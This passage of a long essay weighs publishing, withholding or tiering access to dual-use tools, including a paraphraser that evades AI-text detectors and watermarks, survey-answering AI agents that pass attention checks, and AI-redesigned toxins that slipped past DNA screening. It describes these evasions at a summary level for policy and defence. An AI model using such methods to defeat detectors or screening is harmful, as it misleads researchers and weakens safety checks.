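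GitHub's policy defines technical harm as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. Fraudulent survey answers don't obviously cause any of these, so this particular rule would give GitHub little reason to take down a survey-answering agent.

Removing code, or even banning its author, has limited effect. In 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse published six Windows zero-days, flaws with no patch at the time of release, in six weeks. The code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab banned the researcher within days of each other, according to Notebookcheck's *Nightmare Eclipse banned from GitHub and GitLab, vows July 14 attack* (2026). The researcher moved to a personal blog, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* reported a tenth zero-day in August.

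### Attackers who will build it anyway

The last argument is about who loses when a researcher withholds a tool:

1. Capable attackers can build the tool themselves.
2. Many honest researchers and defenders lack the time, money or skill to do so.
3. So withholding it mostly disarms the honest.

The Exchange attacks fit this argument well, since Chinese hackers had working exploits before Jang published anything. Attackers can also buy exploits. Moore told Roberts in 2006 that he knew of five or six zero-day exploits being sold privately, and that some buyers paid 10 to 15 times as much as the openly advertised programmes.

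AI has strengthened the first premise by making flaws easier to find. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) describes someone called "bikini" who published exploits for at least 15 products without warning the vendors, and who claimed to have found the flaws with AI models such as GPT-5.5 Codex. Criminals could use the same models. Survey fraudsters may not need to build anything, because the ready-made agents that Rilla and colleagues tested require little engineering.

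But the first premise covers only capable attackers, and publishing a tool also gives it to people who could never have built it. SC Media reports that attackers were already exploiting at least two of the flaws in the 2026 release, although this doesn't show that they relied on the published code. Researchers have to measure how much published exploits add to attacks.

The premises are also in tension. Withholding a tool that is easy to build does little harm to honest researchers, who can build it themselves, but withholding one that is hard to build should slow down at least some attackers. The argument works best when attackers have far more money or skill than defenders. That is plausible for a government breaking into email servers, but less so for someone trying to earn $1.50 per survey.

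### An evasion tool released with a defence

A researcher can try to get the benefits of openness while limiting the harm by publishing a defence at the same time. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) did this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They released DIPPER, a language model that rewrites AI-generated paragraphs so that detectors no longer recognise them, along with its code and data.

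With each detector set to flag no more than about 1% of human writing by mistake, paraphrasing cut the share of AI writing that DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%. Watermarked text, in which a model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, remained the most detectable, but its detection rate still fell from 100% to 57.2%. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of the paraphrases with the originals and rated the meaning as nearly or approximately the same about 81% of the time.

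In the proposed defence, an AI company stores everything its model writes and searches that collection for passages that resemble a suspicious text. Paraphrasing changes the words but mostly keeps the meaning, so the search can still find the original. In collections of 15 million texts, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

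The release gave other researchers a common test for their detectors, which is a benefit that supporters of openness hope for. A later version of the paper lists eight studies that had used DIPPER this way, including work on new watermarks, and says there were others. Without the released model, each team would have had to train its own paraphraser on millions of examples or use a weaker one.

Students who wanted to disguise AI-written essays could use DIPPER too. The extra harm may have been small, though this is a guess because Krishna and colleagues did not measure misuse. They found that GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model, paraphrased about as well, but with less control over how much it changed the text. Most of the detectors also performed badly on text from larger models before any paraphrasing.

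The attack was easier to put into use than the defence. Anyone with suitable hardware could run DIPPER as soon as it was out, but only an AI company could build the full defence, because it depends on the company's private records. The defence also can't catch text from models that people run on their own computers. Because searching the records could expose what other users had written, Krishna and colleagues, who had released DIPPER to everyone, suggested offering the detector only to trusted users, such as college teachers, who agreed not to misuse it.

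## The case for withholding

Supporters of withholding argue that some working tools help attackers more than defenders, and that in those cases a researcher can publish a warning without releasing the tool. They would treat an attack tool as cautiously as Krishna and colleagues treated their detector. They can still think that openness is usually good for science.

### True information that does harm

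Much of the vocabulary for this position comes from philosophy. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information because most of the ways it does harm are obvious.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs to do harm. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so experts who single out the most promising ones save an adversary a lot of searching. Bostrom also lists template hazards, which come from examples that people imitate, such as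 a bad role model.

A study of a survey-answering agent can create several of these hazards. The code and prompts are a data hazard, the finding that an agent passes attention checks is an idea hazard, and headlines about the study are an attention hazard. Withholding the code reduces only the data hazard.

Bostrom mentions technologies that make commercial fraud easier as one of the lesser hazards of scientific progress, but he doesn't conclude that researchers should keep them secret. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the risks. His definition establishes only that publishing something true can be a mistake. A researcher still has to estimate who would gain more from publication to decide whether it is a mistake in a particular case.

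### Who gains more from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to make that estimate. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, when AI researchers on both sides of the debate over the decision were borrowing arguments from computer security. They think those arguments transfer badly because software flaws are unusually easy to fix. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it to users, and it removes the flaw completely.

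Security flaws can be harder to fix in door locks than in software. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use. He saw no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, which would mean changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed his own field's custom of publishing weaknesses.

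According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they can understand and apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Code is especially useful to less skilled attackers, because experts can rebuild it from the paper.

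Defenders' gains also depend on what they already knew, what they can apply, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make. That is a good answer to someone racing a rival laboratory, but a weaker one when a product that does the same job is already on sale.

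Their framework covers only how publishing affects misuse, not the ordinary benefits of science. A researcher could therefore find that publishing helps attackers on balance and still reasonably decide to publish.

### Applying the factors to a survey-answering agent

The factors point in different directions for an agent like Westwood's, and often point differently for the findings and for the complete tool.

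| Factor | A survey-answering agent | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Skilled programmers could build one, and ready-made agents can already take surveys | Publishing |
| Could attackers use it? | The complete tool would need little skill, while the answer-generating code still needs something to fill in the pages | Withholding the complete tool |
| Did defenders already know? | They knew that participants used AI, but probably not how well an agent could pass their checks | Publishing the findings |
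| Could defenders use it? | Large platforms could run tests with it, but many individual researchers lack the time | Sharing it at least with platforms |
| Would more people work on a solution? | Several teams published follow-up work within months, without the submission scripts | Publishing the findings |
| Does a solution exist? | Some tests catch some agents, but none removes the underlying weakness | Withholding the complete tool |
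| Would the solution spread? | Each platform and many separate researchers would have to adopt it | Withholding the complete tool |

The most important considerations are about whether the vulnerability can be fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to patch than software. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People identify each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Survey researchers similarly treat a coherent set of answers as a sign that a person gave them.

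Detection is the closest equivalent to a patch, but attackers can adapt to it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the article-writing model Grover, found that once Grover's detector had removed the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch. The detector recovered only after training on many of the new examples. A survey platform could probably add a new check quickly, but it would have to keep replacing its checks as agents improved.

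Screening out agents would also harm some honest participants. Suppose that 5% of a panel's respondents are agents, and that a test catches all of them but also flags 16% of real people. Some of the tests Zhang and colleagues tried flagged an even higher share. For every agent it removed, the test would remove about three real people, who might lose their payment. The researcher would then have to recruit replacements, and the remaining sample might be less representative.

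Recruiting by postal address would be a more lasting fix, since Westwood thinks panels recruited this way are probably immune. But it would give up much of the speed and low cost that drew researchers to online platforms. Surveys can therefore be partly fixed, but slowly, and the burden would fall on researchers and participants who didn't create the problem.

The case for withholding the page-filling code is reasonable, but its main weakness is in the table's first row. If ready-made agents work as well, withholding the scripts protects surveys only from people who want something those agents lack, such as human-like typing or the ability to run cheaply in bulk.

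### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to withhold part of a scientific result ended in publication. It concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people but had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections by May 2012. Two teams with US government funding, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had each found genetic changes that let the virus spread between ferrets in separate cages. Ferrets stand in for people in such experiments, though the viruses might behave differently in humans.

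*Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), written for the US Congress, describes what happened. In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both manuscripts and decided that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. It advised *Nature* and *Science* to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to create a secure way to give those details to scientists who needed them.

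No such system existed, and creating one proved difficult. A World Health Organization panel said that national laws and international agreements complicated the task. Under one agreement, countries supply flu samples in return for a share of the research's benefits. A country that had supplied samples might see restricting the results as a breach and stop sending more. In February 2012 the panel recommended publishing everything.

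The advisory board reconsidered in the spring, after receiving revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and a classified security briefing. In April it unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's revised paper. The majority saw no immediate threat to public health or national security and thought the data might help scientists watch for dangerous strains. All five of Fouchier's mutations had already appeared separately in natural viruses.

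Other facts were also reassuring. Kawaoka's hybrid virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's strain spread less easily than seasonal flu. The board didn't explain how much each consideration mattered, and one dissenting member blamed a flawed review process for the result. *Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own risk assessment, announced they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them in future.

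Opponents of withholding can fairly cite this as a failure, because the board reversed its advice and a leading journal abandoned the method. But the delay lasted only months, and the board used it to gather information it had lacked. If the journals had published in 2011 and the new information had been alarming, a second vote would have come too late. The clearest failure was that there was no way to share the details selectively, so the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody.

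A pandemic caused by misuse of the flu research would be far worse than a survey corrupted by software. But Gottron and Shea note that anyone copying the flu experiments would still have needed technical skill, as with the mousepox paper.

### A drug-discovery program that proposed poisons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors reported that software for designing medicines could also design chemical weapons. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, had invited their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to give a talk on how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. For the talk, the team had the company's program, MegaSyn, search for toxic molecules, which it normally avoids.

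In less than six hours, MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances that it predicted would be more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that this took open-source data, a bit of programming and a 2015 Mac. The team didn't make any of the molecules.

The published article describes the general approach and withholds the details, though the journal's reviewers could see them. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the article, recalls several rounds of cuts. He and his co-authors censored themselves, Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally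 released the article before telling its authors.

It is unclear how much this protected anyone. The general approach can be explained in a sentence, and the article mentions that similar software is freely available, so a competent chemist with programming experience might well fill in the gaps. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) considered the alarm unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. But withholding the details probably hurt defenders very little. They needed to know that ordinary drug-design software could do this, and the article reported that.

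### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The case for withholding was stronger in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased AI models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

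The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code cannot remove them. Owners of affected systems have to switch to different cryptography. The companies recommend the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. Both had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

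In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an effective solution exists but will spread slowly. Publishing the details now would help attackers while most defenders were still replacing their systems. Most defenders would gain little, because they are advised to move to the new standards regardless of which algorithm is weak.

Anthropic does publish some of the weaknesses it finds, and five days earlier it had released research on two of the post-quantum algorithms. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, those weaknesses are theoretical and don't justify abandoning the algorithms. They concern attacks using a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built, whereas the withheld findings affect cryptography already in use. Treating the two differently makes sense if the main concern is what attackers could do before defenders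 are ready.

Withholding also had drawbacks. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which much of the internet uses, were completely broken, or that banks had only days or weeks left. System owners also couldn't tell which of their systems to replace first. The companies said there was no immediate threat only after a week of rumours. Saying so earlier might have prevented some of the alarm without revealing anything useful to attackers.

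### Code that nobody can take back

The cases also illustrate an argument that doesn't depend on knowing exactly how dangerous a tool is. An author can't withdraw code after publishing it, so when the danger is uncertain and more information is on the way, waiting leaves the author free to publish later or keep withholding.

A simple calculation shows when this should settle the matter. Let p be the probability that the code would prove harmful, and H the net harm from publishing it in that case. Let B be the benefit of publishing it now if it is harmless, and D the part of that benefit that would disappear during a delay. If the delay reveals which case is true, the two policies have these expected values:

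- Publish now: (1 − p)B − pH
- Wait, then publish only if the code is harmless: (1 − p)(B − D)

Waiting is better whenever pH is greater than (1 − p)D. The total benefit, B, cancels out, so the only benefit left in the comparison is D, the part that a delay would destroy.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the code is harmful. Publishing it would bring a benefit of 100 if it is harmless and do 200 in damage if it is harmful, and a delay would reduce the benefit by 10. Publishing now has an expected value of 70. Waiting to find out whether the code is harmful, and publishing only if it is harmless, has an expected value of 81. An author can therefore believe that publication would probably do good and still have a reason to wait.

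The result depends on learning something during the delay. The H5N1 board did, but an author who withholds the code and forgets about it may learn nothing, and readers then lose the whole benefit of release. For a survey-answering agent, the author might learn that platforms can reliably detect it or that equally good agents are on sale. An author who relies on this argument should say what evidence would change the decision and when they will next look for it.

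Waiting isn't fully reversible either. Code released three years late may depend on a language model that is no longer available. A defender who would have used the code to protect a particular study can't go back and protect it.

Withheld code can also leak. The National Academies warned in 2017 that digital storage makes sensitive research increasingly vulnerable to hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models and restricted access to their findings. An academic who keeps the only copy of a fraud tool on a university laptop is unlikely to have comparable protection. If several teams hold similar tools, the one least worried about misuse can also publish and undo everyone else's restraint, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

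These problems are easier to avoid before the tool exists. The National Academies found that intervening early in a project is likely to work better than waiting until publication. Ekins, after his own experience, advises researchers to ask whether they should do the work at all. A team studying survey fraud could, for instance, build an agent that works only on its own test survey, as Panda and colleagues did.

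### What attackers learn from the announcement

One objection is that withholding comes too late once the author has announced the result. Bostrom himself observes that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. He adds that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, and it became a bestseller.

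Announcing a dangerous result can give others the idea of pursuing it, but that is an odd reason to release the code. Someone worried about this risk should want to withhold the announcement too. Publishing the code adds a data hazard to the idea hazard the announcement already creates.

The announcement and the code also help different people. If Shevlane and Dafoe are right, a scientific insight mainly helps attackers who could almost have reached it themselves, while code helps those with much less skill. Someone who reads that an AI agent can pass attention checks still has to build or find one, but someone with production code could start almost immediately.

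Authors can also choose how much to reveal about a weakness. In their December 2026 statement, the companies disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but not where. This may encourage attackers to look, but they would have to find the weaknesses themselves. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can only delay adversaries, but the delay gives people time to replace their cryptography. Westwood had less to gain from vagueness because many participants were already using AI to answer surveys, and researchers needed to know which of their checks had stopped working.

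### Attention without scrutiny

A second objection concerns the author's motives. A researcher who announces a frightening tool and then withholds it gets publicity without the risk that somebody will run the code and find it disappointing. The Urbina article attracted a lot of publicity. Ekins lists contact with the White House, an invitation to a chemical-weapons workshop in The Hague, a phone call from the FBI, approaches from companies with business ideas, and coverage in outlets from *The Economist* to the BBC. He himself wonders whether the work should have happened, even though publishing it got more people talking about misuse.

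Bostrom raises a broader version of this worry, that policies restricting information have often served special interests and outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also thinks the best reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of honest reporting.

Supporters of withholding can reply that work can be scrutinized without being published to everyone. Urbina's reviewers had access to the details that readers never saw. In the cryptography case, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer told journalists the discovery was new and valid two days before the companies' statement.

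Such checks have some value, but less than open testing. Urbina's reviewers had access to the details but may not have run the program. The British agency offered a verdict without evidence and referred questions about the secrecy to its American counterpart. It also works closely with the government that helped decide what to disclose.

For a survey-answering agent, the journal could get a more convincing check with little effort by asking an independent reviewer to measure the completion rate, which Westwood's manuscript does not report. If an author refused even that, the refusal would be hard to defend as a way to prevent misuse.

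## The case for tiered release, and how a tiered system works

An author who withholds code but lets one outside reviewer run it is already giving different readers different access. Tiered release makes that exception a policy. Its supporters argue that the parts of a project that could do harm only partly overlap with the parts that science needs, and that most people who might misuse the project are not the people who have a good use for it. Treating every part and every reader alike therefore either gives harmful parts to people who might misuse them or keeps useful parts from researchers who need them.

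A researcher who builds a survey-answering agent, for instance, could publish its stored answers but share the scripts that fill in pages only with survey platforms that want to test their bot detection. Fraudsters could use the scripts if they were public, but statisticians need the answers to recount the agent's errors, and platforms need the scripts for a realistic test.

This works only to the extent that a project's dangerous parts can be separated from the rest. Sometimes a single component is both the contribution and the danger, and then the author can only give different readers different levels of access. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 prompts for testing which biology questions AI models refuse, combines both approaches. Under its scheme, models would withhold the knowledge most closely tied to catastrophe from everyone, explain general methods of virus engineering to verified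 researchers, and answer ordinary biology questions for anybody. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, writes that managing access to biological data "cannot be an all-or-nothing approach".

### The Paraphrase Project

The most complete working example of tiered release comes from biology. A laboratory that wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, whose software first compares the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available AI tools to design thousands of versions of the toxin ricin, changing its sequence while trying to preserve its structure. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the screening software at two large synthesis companies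 missed these versions.

Nobody made the proteins, so the study couldn't establish how many would have been toxic. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a follow-up by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, says the true severity of the weakness therefore remains unclear.

Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and assembled a confidential team modelled on the emergency-response teams that handle software flaws. They reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well join. Wittmann recalled on Microsoft's research podcast that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. To test whether the patch worked for more than ricin, the team rewrote 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) and improved the software further. In about July 2024, it told synthesis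 companies worldwide about the weakness and where to get the patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Science* more than a year later.

Up to that point the team was practising coordinated disclosure. The repair seems to have lasted. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched tools on shorter fragments of rewritten proteins. Two reliably detected fragments of just 50 nucleotides (the letters of the DNA code), which is better than the standard in the US government's screening framework. Upgrades improved the other two.

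Even with the patches, the team had to decide what to do with the rewritten sequences and the code that had produced them. By Wittmann's account, deciding what to publish and how took between a year and a half and nearly two years, much longer than the experiments.

### How the access system works

Some of the experts the team consulted wanted everything public so that people could repeat and extend the work, while others thought the details would be too useful to an attacker. The team left the most sensitive details out of the manuscript it sent to *Science*, and the peer reviewers asked for them. The team then arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to hold the restricted material and decide who may have it. *Science* accepted this arrangement, which Horvitz describes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The US advisory board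 had wanted something similar for the H5N1 flu papers in 2011, but no such system existed then.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that the approach is about "what gets you out" rather than "what gets you in", meaning that the committee expects to approve most people and looks for reasons to refuse. An applicant without a recognisable institution can explain why, and anyone the committee rejects receives a list of reasons and can dispute them.

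The team sorted the restricted material into three tiers by how much each item would help a wrongdoer who could otherwise assemble the method from open-source tools. The rewritten sequences might save such a person a little work. A record of which sequences the screening software caught might save quite a bit more, and the complete code would save them from having to build the method at all. By the same standard, a log of which survey answers got past which platform's checks would belong in a higher tier than the answers themselves.

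Asking what each item added also let the team publish more. According to Alexanian, the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the December 2024 preprint left out.

Approved users sign an agreement that is suited to the material they receive and includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, though Microsoft doesn't describe a test or a date for this. Regular retesting could provide one. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, would like the study repeated every six months because the AI tools keep changing.

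If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation takes over. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material and running the programme indefinitely, an idea borrowed from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. An author who offers code "on request" usually has no such arrangements, so access can end when the author loses interest or changes email address.

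Microsoft's accounts date from the month it announced the system, when Alexanian called it a pilot. They give no figures on requests, approvals or refusals, which makes it hard to judge how well the system controls access. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of employees' emotions at work, sets a better standard for reporting. Its three-person access committee promises a decision within 14 business days and publishes yearly statistics on the number of applicants, the approval rate and the reasons for refusals.

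### Sharing malware samples

Security researchers have used simpler versions of tiered release for years. For *DREBIN*, Arp and colleagues (2014) collected 5,560 malicious Android apps to test a program that detects such apps on a phone. Other researchers needed the same apps to compare their detectors fairly, but the apps were working malware, so Arp and colleagues gave them only to people who asked and whose identity they could check. The collection became a standard test set for research on Android malware, so a modest check evidently didn't keep scientists from using it. It is harder to say whether the check kept any criminals out, since they had other ways to get malicious apps.

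In 2012, Zhou and Jiang began sharing an earlier collection of more than 1,200 samples, the Android Malware Genome Project, on similar terms. They stopped at the end of 2015, citing limited resources and the graduation of the students involved. The IBBIS endowment and succession plan are meant to prevent this kind of ending.

### Matching the check to the hazard

IBBIS wrote its rules for one study. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a general scheme for NTI in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They based it partly on interviews with people who had run such systems or considered running one. The scheme sorts tools into four risk levels by how much each one would help someone design a pathogen or toxin. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many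 organisms.

| Risk level | Who may have the complete tool | Who may use a hosted version | How the custodian checks someone who wants the complete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone | No check |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone | Confirms an email address or phone number, and an affiliation |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users | Also confirms identity by a call or an official document, and looks for publications or other links to science |
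| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it | Also checks project plans, through funding documents or a colleague who knows the work |

At every level above the lowest, someone who uses a hosted version only has to pass the check for the next level down, because the owner keeps control of the tool.

The risk levels concern biology, but matching checks to hazards would work for fraud tools too. For example, anyone could download a survey agent's analysis code, but a researcher who wanted the scripts that fill in live survey pages would have to describe a specific study, say which survey the agent would take, and name someone who could confirm the plan.

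In the six case studies behind the framework, small organisations mentioned the cost of legal advice, hosting and staff time, while US national laboratories already had lawyers, computers and procedures in place. One small organisation, which Carter and Butchello don't name, closely resembles IBBIS because it held rewritten sequences and a tool from a study of DNA screening. It expected to spend time on every applicant and to need legal advice about export controls.

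A tier can be so restrictive that, for most scientists, it hardly differs from withholding. A group at a national laboratory built a detailed model of epidemics in the United States, and its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The group runs the model for federal agencies that ask and briefs them on the results, but it has found few journals willing to publish work based on a model that outsiders can't obtain.

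### Grading data, and keeping it in one place

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade data instead of tools. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural virus. At level 2 a custodian would verify researchers' identities, at level 3 it would also approve each use, and at level 4 it would screen researchers in advance.

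The proposal assumes that AI models learn dangerous abilities from particular kinds of data. Some evidence supports this. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. If so, restricting a small part of the data might remove much of the hazard and leave nearly everything else open. But Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from ordinary sequence data alone.

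A sensible restriction can also become harmful when circumstances change. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the possibility that the levels would have restricted much of the early research on the coronavirus. Bloomfield and colleagues address this by proposing that policymakers lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They would also guarantee researchers a quick decision and an appeal to a neutral party. A fraud tool needs a similar exception. If criminals start using an equivalent agent on a large scale, defenders will need the code quickly, and there will be less reason to keep it from anyone else.

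The proposal relies on trusted research environments for the two highest levels. Approved researchers bring their code to the data, work inside a sealed system and take out only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers in England study health records this way.

The idea would suit a survey-answering agent rather well. A researcher could submit a questionnaire, let the agent answer it inside the sealed system, and take away the answers and the results of any detection tests. No user would hold a copy of the agent, and it would never reach a live survey. This deals with the main objection to offering an attack tool as a hosted service. A platform that wanted to test detection on its own live pages would still need the scripts, though. Bloomfield and colleagues consider these environments expensive enough that Congress should fund one for small laboratories, but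 much of the expense in their case is computing power for training AI models, which a survey agent wouldn't need.

### Letting institutions vouch for people

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows its approach from banks, which must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments. Its three tiers are layers of checks that apply to the same user, not grades of hazard. First, a university, company or other research institution vouches for the researcher. Software then screens what the researcher produces with the AI tool, and the host watches over time for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

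Suppose two researchers generate sequences resembling viral proteins, and the software flags both. A reviewer clears the one who is developing an influenza vaccine, but looks more closely at the one who said they were studying mitochondria. Researchers without an institution would need one to sponsor them. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of users they had excluded.

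Most of this requires a hosted service, because the owner of downloadable code can't see what people do with it. Vouching would still work for downloads. A custodian who can't easily judge a stranger can ask a named official at the stranger's university to countersign, which is quicker than an investigation and gives the university something to lose. Vouching suits survey research less well than biology. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone with no institution to use tools that could design a pandemic virus, but many people who run surveys, including freelance pollsters and journalists, have no research institution.

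### Making a template that teaches without working

A tiered release also needs a public part, and a paper alone is often not enough. A good template, for example, lets other researchers run their own experiments. To decide what to publish, the author can start by listing the paper's claims and what a reader would need to check each one. Parts that no claim depends on are obvious candidates to leave out of the public release.

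Tiered release works better when the method and the capability are in different files. Carter and Butchello point out that the code for an AI model may be enough for readers to judge its developer's contribution. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, provide far more of its capability. A fraud tool rarely divides that cleanly, but the part that connects it to a live system is often separate.

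The withheld code has to be absent from the public release, as it is in the malware study *Whetstones*. Code-sharing sites keep earlier versions of files, so an author who deletes the withheld scripts and then makes the project public may publish them anyway. Copying only the files meant for release into a new project avoids this. Comments and test files need checking too, since they can describe a missing component well enough for someone to rebuild it.

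The author should replace the missing part with something harmless so that the template runs. For a survey agent, this could be a mock questionnaire on the reader's own computer that accepts answers in a format no commercial platform uses. Readers could swap in a different language model, try out new attention checks and watch the agent stay in character. Panda and colleagues' public test survey offers much of this, but their agent completes ordinary web pages, so adapting it to a real target would take less work.

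Readers also need a way to check the results they can't reproduce. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a biosecurity screening system, leaves out three data sources, two of them because of licences. It instead provides summary figures, directions for obtaining each source and the values that a correct analysis should produce. An author withholding dangerous code could similarly publish the tool's stored output, the expected error counts and instructions for requesting the rest.

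Before releasing the template, the author should test how hard it is to complete. A capable programmer who has never seen the full tool could try to get the template working on a test system, with help from a current AI coding agent, while the author records how long it takes. A second programmer could attempt the same thing from the paper alone. If the template saves a lot of time, the author should take more out. If both programmers finish in an afternoon, which could well happen with a survey agent, withholding the missing part provides very little protection.

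### What a research-purpose agreement should contain

Carter and Butchello found no standard licence for biological AI tools, and some of the organisations they interviewed had paid lawyers to write their own. EBRC (2026), a US consortium for engineering biology, wants the White House's science offices to create a single data-use agreement for biological data. An author sharing a fraud tool can borrow most of the terms from existing agreements.

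A good application form helps with vetting. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Five Safe Data Access Request application form* (2021) combines the questions that many British data custodians were already asking and groups them under the "Five Safes": people, projects, data, settings and outputs. FITBIR's *Data Access Request* (2026), for a US collection of brain-injury research, puts the request and the data use agreement in one document, which makes it easier to hold applicants to the purpose they gave.

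For a survey-answering agent, the agreement itself might cover the following.

| Term | What the parties should agree |
|---|---|
| People | Who will have access, with a signature from someone who can answer for the institution |
| Material | The exact files and version, limited to what the project needs |
| Purpose | The study in question; any other use needs a new request |
| Targets | Only surveys that the recipient runs, or whose owner and platform have consented in writing |
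| Onward transfer | No sharing of the code, or of anything from which others could reconstruct it |
| Further development | No work to make the agent harder to detect, unless the approved study requires it |
| Storage | Where the code will be, and who can open it |
| Publication | Freedom to publish any finding, but not the restricted code |
| Incidents | A deadline for reporting a loss or leak |
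| Ending | An expiry date, deletion of copies, and release from the terms if the author makes the code public |

*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether AI models give away dangerous biomedical information, may share its most hazardous prompts and responses with people who state a purpose, an affiliation and a plan for handling the material. Recipients should agree not to redistribute it, use it to enhance a model's capabilities or print sensitive content, and they may get only the smallest part their project requires. *WELD*'s committee can also grant partial access. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature instead of a click on "I agree".

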